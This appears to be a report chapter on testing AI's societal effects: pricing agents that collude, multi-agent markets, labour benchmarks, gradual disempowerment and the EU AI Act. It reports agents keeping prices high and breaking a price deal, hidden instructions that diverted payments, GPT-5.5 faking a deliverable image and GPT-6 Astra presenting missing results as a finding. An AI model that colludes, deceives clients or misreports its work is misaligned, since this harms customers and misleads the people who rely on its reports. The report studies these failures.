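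High prices can last without any agreement if sellers expect undercutting to start a price war. In this market, each seller earns about 0.34 per round, per potential customer, when both charge 1.92. A seller who undercuts to the most profitable price earns about 0.41 for one round. If the rival then cuts its price too and both fall back to the competitive level, each earns only 0.22. One round of price war therefore loses the seller about 0.12, more than the 0.07 gained by undercutting. The agents expressed concern about price wars in their written plans, and when the researchers altered these texts, prices changed as this explanation predicts.

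Testing either agent alone would reveal no problem, because each sets a sensible price, monitors its competitor, and follows a lawful instruction to make money. The harm to customers arises only when the two agents interact.

Newer models sometimes collude more openly when they can talk to each other. In a multiplayer version of Vending-Bench in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began coordinating prices after learning that they would share a busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In Hammond's terms, this is collusion followed by conflict.

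Seven weeks later, Andon Labs reported no collusion among Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. This result is welcome, but it comes from only four games. If these models colluded in half of all games, a set of four would still show no collusion about 6% of the time.

### A market with hundreds of agents

*Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used a larger market. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 agents for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. Each customer agent received a request, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid. The researchers invented the customers and the menus, so they knew the best deal for each customer and could measure how much value customers lost when their agents chose worse ones.

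With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome. Their choices got worse as the market grew and the search returned more options. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer that arrived, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In a real market, businesses would soon discover this and spend their money on replying faster. A test in which a customer agent sees all its offers at once would not reveal this bias.

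Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses cheat by using fake credentials, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, while the strongest hidden instructions diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the cheating businesses. Both models are now old, so the percentages would surely be different today. The more lasting lesson is that a market's safety depended on which models took part, which no single developer controls or even knows before a release.

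### How agents that pass alone fail together

Agents can fail together because they share a fault. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one firm fails per day on average, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 firms use the same model and the same unusual input triggers the fault, they all fail together on one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and each firm's own test shows a 1% failure rate, so only someone who looks at all the firms at once can tell the cases apart.

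Buying AI models from different suppliers does less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. These correlations matter for oversight as well as for markets, because many safeguards use one model to check another.

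The other route is feedback, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and would have to buy a copy. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, which turns $100 into more than $20 million in 52 rounds. The price peaked at about $23.7 million. Testing either program against a competitor with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem.

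Language-model agents don't follow such rigid rules, and one might well notice that a textbook should not cost a million dollars. But they react to each other through many more channels than price, including reviews, messages and shared files, so there are more feedback loops to check. Agents can also fail to coordinate when each is correct by its own standards. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving agents trained on the conventions of different countries. When an emergency vehicle approaches, each moves aside in the way it learned, and together they block the road.

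Methods for catching faults shared by many agents are immature. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for red-teaming several agents working together, and say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. Banking supervisors use an older method to find shared faults, putting many banks through the same hypothetical crisis at once.

### How far to trust a simulated market

A simulation can show that a failure is possible. Fish and colleagues showed that ordinary instructions can lead language models to set high prices. Predicting how often this will happen, or how much customers will lose, is a much stronger claim. Their simulated market had two sellers, no new entrants, a fixed demand formula and no competition-law oversight. A new seller attracted by the high prices might have brought them down.

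A simulation's results depend on its agents as well as its rules. *OASIS*, a 2024 system by Ziyi Yang and colleagues, simulates social networks with up to a million users and reproduces familiar patterns such as the spread of news and the growth of extreme opinions. But its agents went along with the group more readily than people do. A million copies of a few models may be less varied than a thousand people, so adding agents doesn't by itself make a simulation more realistic.

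Vending-Bench is a rare case in which the same company ran both a simulation and a real version, and the comparison does not reflect very well on the simulation. Version 2 includes difficult customers and dishonest suppliers partly because running the real machines had shown how much they mattered. It is much less clear that the first simulation had predicted how real customers would behave, such as the employees who wanted to buy tungsten.

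*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Stephanie Assad and colleagues, 2024) examined the German petrol market after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software, much as laboratory simulations of simpler pricing algorithms would suggest. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it. Anyone who tested the software for only a few weeks, even in the real market with real customers, would have concluded that it was harmless.

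To validate a simulation properly, researchers would need to use it to predict something they don't already know. They could first set it up to match a past market and check whether it reproduces what happened when pricing software arrived. They could then vary the models, the instructions and the number of sellers, and discard any finding that depends on one phrase in a prompt. The most convincing test would be to publish the simulation's forecasts, release the product in some towns or trades but not others, and then compare the forecasts with actual prices, complaints and failures. OpenAI already checks its forecasts of individual replies against real conversations.

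Markets are hard to experiment on, though, because a million transactions in one market are still, in an important sense, a single observation. By the sample-size formula used for trials on people, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between markets with the agents and markets without them would take about 174 separate markets in each group. Petrol stations in small towns could provide that many. But a national stock exchange or a worldwide app store is a single market, so a developer would have to rely on the simulation or on close monitoring after release.

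## Effects on jobs and institutions

Labour is the best test case for society-wide effects of AI, even though a national labour market is hard to experiment on. Researchers can compare test results on how well models do paid work with payroll records of who has a job.

### What tests of work tasks measure

OpenAI created the test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to estimate AI's economic relevance before people adopt it widely. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wage bills, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the best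 model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, most of them from the platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent in the first round passed on 2.5% of projects, and some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

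These two results appeared within weeks of each other but give very different impressions of how close AI was to doing people's jobs. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which AI does well, while many of the freelance projects call for animation, sound or 3D models. The table also includes APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

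| Test | Average time a professional needs | Who judges | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Professionals | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Human evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026, revised test) |

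The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, and the September score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Newer models often have scores only on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares models with one another. Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 points and Opus 5 scored 1,824, according to the software company Vellum. These points rank the models but don't show how either compares with a professional.

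Part of the remarkable rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index reflects better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A score of 41.3% on only 240 projects also has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

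Models' rankings also depend on the test. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as much as Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). But Opus 5.5 was still ahead on GDPval-AA, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

AI judges are cheaper than people but can badly misjudge absolute quality. The Center for AI Safety built one that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% on the freelance projects, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The Center also found that success did not fall on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons for software are therefore a poor guide to which other jobs an agent could do.

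To approximate a real job, Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for an employee, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models also fell short of Epoch's standard. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

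GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out much of what people do at work. GDPval gives the model all the context it needs, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and conversations with clients. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking. That seems right for most jobs, but not for those that consist mainly of self-contained tasks. Many people in those jobs are beginners.

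### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the best-known evidence on workers starting their careers. It uses records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. An update in November 2025 put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

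Critics offer other explanations for the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax rules made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed these explanations by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. This removes the effect of any shock that hits a whole firm equally, but not of one that hits its software projects harder than its other work. The timing also raises doubts about AI as the cause, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it.

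Broader studies have found little effect. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. These findings are compatible with the payroll study. If young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment lowers total employment by only about 0.3%, even if none of those who lose work find other jobs.

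The fall in employment among young workers became visible too late to affect the release of the models that may have caused it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which reported the fall, appeared almost three years after ChatGPT.

### From a task score to a job

A model's test score can double without any change in employment, because employers first have to adopt the model. To do so, they may have to change their software, get approval from their lawyers and find someone to check the output. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and that their spread required changes in regulation, culture and procedures.

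*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows how much adoption matters. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by only about 0.66% over the decade. The adoption assumption alone, which no test of a model could have provided, reduced his estimate by more than three quarters. Today's models are far more capable than the ones behind his figures, so the forecast may prove much too low.

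Prices and demand matter next. Suppose AI reduces the human work in each translated page by 40%, labour is the only cost, and competition forces translation firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 0.6 of its old level. If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, customers buy 0.6^(−ε) times as many pages. The total amount of human work is then multiplied by

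0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1 − ε)

If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, work for translators falls by about 23%. It stays the same if ε is 1 and rises by 29% if ε is 1.5. If firms keep the saving as profit instead of lowering the price, work falls by 40%. The same model, with the same score, could therefore reduce jobs in one trade and increase them in another.

Firms also reorganise work. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average US urban bank branch from about 20 to 13, but this made branches cheaper, so banks opened 43% more of them. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling services. Something similar may be happening in freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found shifting demand for freelancers' services, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both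 companies benefit from positive findings, though the study does examine what clients bought.

Policy can affect jobs more than a model's capabilities do. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, hospitals will keep employing doctors however well a model scores on diagnostic tests.

A test of a model cannot include these steps because they depend on competitors, customers, managers and lawmakers, some of whom will react to the model. A developer could study the steps before release, but the result would be an economic forecast, with the test score as one of many inputs.

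### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that, beyond losing income, people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system rebels or seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that loses their cooperation is in trouble. They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to tax their citizens and often give them less say.

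Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again. A defender can answer that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners vote and have relatives who work. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross finds that oil helps autocrats stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. Being needed is plausibly one of several things that protect people, but nobody knows how well the others would protect them without it.

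The argument also assumes that AI will greatly reduce the need for people, in government and culture as well as in ordinary jobs. Many economists would object, citing comparative advantage, that the work of a person who is worse than a machine at everything is still worth paying for, because the machine's time is limited and has better uses. But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, and there is no shortage of AI, no employer has a reason to pay that person much more than ten cents for the hour.

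People may continue to want human nurses, teachers and priests, though perhaps not enough of them to employ most of the population. People could also live on investments or state benefits instead of wages, but they would then depend on the state to protect their property or keep paying them, and it is unclear why it would. For now, the loss of most jobs to AI is a forecast. People still have to check and repair models' work, and total employment has hardly changed.

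The last premise is that many individually acceptable deployments can add up to a large loss of human influence. A tax office that automates its letters and a ministry that lets a model draft its rules may both serve the public better. But suppose that each year institutions hand over to AI 2% of the decisions people still make. No single year's change would look alarming, but after 35 years people would make only about half as many decisions as before. Competition discourages anyone from stopping, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that don't. A loss of influence in one area can also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence politics.

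People might drift into a situation that nobody wanted even if they noticed it happening and each had a loyal and capable AI adviser. Better advice to individuals doesn't solve a collective action problem, because the adviser might correctly tell each person to go along. A worker who refuses to use AI gains little by refusing alone, just as one driver can't clear a traffic jam by staying at home.

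Societies have solved such problems before, through labour laws and environmental treaties. They did so while the people affected could still strike, vote or withhold taxes, so success this time depends largely on whether people act before they lose that leverage. An office may also find it difficult to stop relying on AI if the people who knew the work have left or lost the skill. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking indicators such as the share of income that goes to human labour. A falling share would be a useful warning, although it can have causes other than AI.

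The argument shows that testing whether each model is honest, obedient and hard to misuse would not rule out disempowerment, because every model in the scenario could pass those tests. It doesn't establish that disempowerment is likely.

### Preparing for effects that no test can measure

Before a release, a developer or government can work through scenarios for how AI might affect wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models work as a collection of tasks that vary in complexity, with AI taking over more complex ones over time. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, but they collapse if the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit and AI reaches it. They may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. A government can't use the model to predict which of these futures will happen, but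 it can use it to decide what to monitor and to check whether its pension and tax systems would survive each one.

Structured forecasts are more specific. A developer could ask independent experts for the probability that, two years after a release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in customer service will be at least 10% lower. The experts would give one probability assuming the release goes ahead and another assuming it doesn't. If the forecasts were published, others could later score the ones whose assumption came true. Forecasters would take a long time to earn trust, however, because they would get only one result every two years.

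For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI's abilities mostly improved continuously and across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This offers some hope that forecasts can work, and steady progress is easier to plan for. But because the progress is broad, a displaced worker may find that AI is improving at neighbouring jobs too.

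Evaluators can also assess the society that will receive the model. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (the ability to respond to a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures that reduce the risk). For cyberattacks, these indicators could include reliance on digital services, the quality of incident response and the supply of future security specialists.

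Gandhi and colleagues developed indicators only for cyber, chemical and biological risks. A version for labour could measure how many workers are in exposed jobs, how many of them qualify for unemployment benefits and how quickly training programmes can expand. Their trial on Australia suggests that this would be difficult. Recent data were often hard to find, and the researchers could not say whether Australia was well prepared because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable scores from other countries. The framework is useful for finding gaps to fix, but it cannot yet support a decision to approve or refuse a release.

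### Whether one model can be responsible

Researchers can sometimes trace an effect to one release. ChatGPT had no close rivals when it appeared in 2022. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after its release, and found that those in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Tracing an effect to one release would be much harder now that several companies release similar models within weeks of one another.

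Suppose a call centre will cut 100 jobs if models A and B are both available. If only one is available, it will use that one and cut 95. Blocking either model alone would therefore save five jobs. These two separate effects add up to ten jobs, but blocking both models would save all 100.

If either of two models would eliminate the same 100 jobs, a regulator that compared each release with blocking that model alone would count no job losses and approve both. Counting all 100 jobs against each model would be no better, because the regulator would then have to refuse a new model that made almost no difference. The same difficulty applies to gradual disempowerment, where each deployment may contribute very little.

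A rule that judges models one at a time suits dangers that a single model can create, such as help with a biological weapon. For jobs and institutions, it makes more sense to assess all similar models together, sector by sector, and to repeat the assessment as adoption grows. Judging models one at a time is also a problem for US bills that name labour-market harm. Each developer could still have to supply evidence, including test scores by occupation and records of the kinds of work people use its model for. If the assessment found serious harm, the remedy would more often be to change taxes, benefits or the rules for using AI in a particular institution than to withdraw one model, since employers could switch to another.

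## The European Union: a legal duty to evaluate for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act also assesses general-purpose models one at a time, and it legally requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two tracks that involve testing before release. One covers general-purpose models with EU systemic risk, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The other covers high-risk systems, meaning AI products for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants.

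### Checks on high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. The maker of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and security. The maker must choose measures and thresholds beforehand and test the system against them.

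For most uses, including recruitment and education, the maker does this assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment under product-safety law. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

Testing before sale works better here than for a general-purpose model, because the tester knows what the product is for. The Act also lets makers try out many of these systems on consenting people in real conditions for up to six months, and extend the trial by another six. A trial of that length could show whether recruiters gradually stop reading applications themselves, but the Act doesn't require one.

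Makers do not have to comply yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The original proposal for this law tied the delay to whether technical standards and the assessment system were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The duties do not apply to an ordinary chatbot unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

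### Which models carry EU systemic risk

EU law sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that build on the model.

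The Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model qualifies above 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb gives a model's total:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. Training the version with 405 billion weights therefore took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The version with 70 billion weights took about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. Kirk and colleagues used this smaller version in their trial, where a warm personality was enough to increase people's attachment. The threshold roughly indicates what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to how the model affects its users.

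The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include how many people and businesses use it. The more pressing problem may be that too many models exceed the threshold. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute page that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold, and they want the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

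### What developers must do, and who can stop them

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act does not specify which tests to run or for how long.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September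 2026 (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Despite these strong powers, the AI Office does not have to approve a model before its release. A developer that follows the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report by that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore start reading about a model's risks when millions of people are already using it.

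### From a wide list to four required risks

The Code of Practice supplies details that the Act leaves out. It is voluntary, but CSET expects signatories to be presumed to comply with the Act. According to the Code itself, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, but Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

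In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues sets out a four-step process. The developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It may release the model only once it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote itself in advance.

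This process always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also list other risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and the risk of concentration of power. From this list, the developer must keep the risks that meet the three conditions in the legal definition.

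The table follows five risks through this process. The third column is a matter of judgement, and a developer could argue for different answers.

| Risk | Place on the wide list | Specific to the most advanced capabilities? | Always assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Public security | Mostly | Yes |
| A covert campaign to sway voters | Democratic processes | Partly | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
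| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Public mental health | Probably not | No |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Economic security | Depends on the work | No |
| Pricing agents that keep prices high together | Economic security | Probably not | No |

Most slow and societal effects fail the first condition because they don't need an advanced model. Agents based on GPT-4 could keep prices high in a simulated market, and a chatbot can foster dependence by being warm and always available. Job losses are less clear. The loss of a junior analyst's job is arguably specific to the newest agents' capabilities if only they can do the work, but if an older model can do it too, the developer can leave the risk out, even if many people lose work.

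Speed matters less. The Code lists features that count towards treating a risk as systemic. One is that the harm can happen quickly, but others are that it is hard to reverse and that it grows with the model's reach. Many slow effects fit these last two descriptions well.

A developer does not have to study people or institutions even when a societal risk meets the three conditions. The Code requires up-to-date evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what the model's setting allows it to do, such as using tools. Because of the "and/or", a developer could test how persuasive its model is without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. The Code mentions studies of people using the model, simulations and surveys of vulnerable groups, but only as examples of methods.

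Harmful manipulation comes closest to covering slow effects on users. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and notes that long conversations can make this easier. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users probably would not have counted, since nobody was using the flattery to steer people towards a goal.

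### Why the drafters narrowed the list

In March 2025, the drafters explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) that they had narrowed the required list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the legal definition demands. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its laws on digital services and digital markets.

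An earlier draft had asked developers to forecast when their models would reach each level of risk. The third draft asked them to forecast only dangerous capabilities, because people consulted on the text had objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. Those outcomes are harder to predict, so an assessment limited to what developers can predict will miss most societal harm.

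In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objects to both the legal reading and the reliance on other laws. On the legal reading, CDT points out that the Act describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Some social harms may therefore be specific to advanced capabilities.

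The legal objection has some merit, but the drafters had little choice. The legal definition requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and a voluntary code cannot remove that condition. The definition mentions reach as a way for such a risk to have a large impact, so reach cannot replace the condition.

CDT is more convincing on the other laws. The rules for high-risk systems apply only to listed uses, and even then the maker must address only the risks it can reduce through its product's design. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can do little about a bias in that model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large online platforms and search engines. CDT concludes that some risks will fall outside all of these laws, which seems right for emotional dependence on a chatbot. The model's developer can classify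 it as unrelated to advanced capabilities, and the high-risk rules don't apply because talking to a lonely person isn't a listed use.

The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. The third draft had called its wider list "other types of risks for potential consideration", while the final Code requires developers to consider the risks on it. It also added public mental health, economic security and concentration of power to the examples. It kept the condition about advanced capabilities.

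### Outside evaluators and their time

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the process.

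The second exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add to the risk, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work on weapons risks. It would be less reliable for effects on users, because training a model to sound warmer can leave its benchmark scores almost unchanged.

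Evaluators must also get enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. This suggests that practice does not yet match the Code's example, though it doesn't show a breach, since the 20 days are not a fixed minimum.

Twenty business days would be a real improvement for tests of cyberattacks or autonomous research, but too short for a study of users like the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, because evaluators must also design the test, correct its errors and analyse the results in that time.

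### Monitoring after release

The Code requires developers to gather information after release on whether a risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, talking to affected groups and supporting independent research. Developers must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the released model and, where it exists, to a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

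This access would help evaluators find new ways around a model's safeguards. It is less useful for studying slow effects, because evaluators get the model but not the records of how people use it.

Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These deadlines apply when the model's involvement led to the harm or the developer reasonably suspects it did. Slow effects seldom produce such incidents. If a chatbot made each of its users slightly lonelier, no single user's case would be serious enough to report, even if the total harm were large.

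A signatory must also update its report on a model when it has reason to think its case that the model's risk is acceptable no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The rule depends on the developer recognizing that the change matters. OpenAI expected users to notice little difference after the GPT-4o update, so it would probably have seen no need for a new assessment.

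For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will release a better one in less than a month. Developers now replace their best models so often that few may last six months. Each new model needs its own report, but the timetable does not require anyone to review how six months of using the old model affected people.

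### What safety benchmarks can identify

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to decide which models pose systemic risk under EU law. One of the resulting studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), examines safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and tendencies rather than general ability. The study gives Vanschoren's view, not the Commission's.

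Vanschoren finds that these benchmarks can reveal dangers that general ability scores miss. A model that does poorly in mathematics may still readily help with a cyberattack. On AI Luminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models gave unsafe responses more than 10% of the time. He proposes that regulators classify models by demonstrated harmful tendencies as well as by capabilities. To limit the cost, he suggests giving every model a cheap first test and reserving thorough tests for models that do well on it, show warning signs or have a sensitive use.

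The quality of the benchmarks varied widely across the four required risks. In 2025 Vanschoren considered the tests for cyber offence quite mature and those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. In one manipulation test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another AI, rather than a human, to hand over money. Many safety benchmarks also covered only narrow topics or used AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. *Bench-2-CoP* found similar gaps when it matched benchmark questions to the Code.

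Laboratories now have better private tests, so Vanschoren's ranking may be out of date. His more general point should hold for longer: a fixed set of questions cannot reveal harmful interactions that nobody foresaw, so regulators also need red-teaming and monitoring after release. Safety benchmarks could help the AI Office decide which models to examine more closely, but they give it almost no information about jobs, skills or dependence.

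### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It promised not to penalise signatories during that year if they were working towards full compliance in good faith, according to its question-and-answer page. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

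The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models classified under EU law as posing systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

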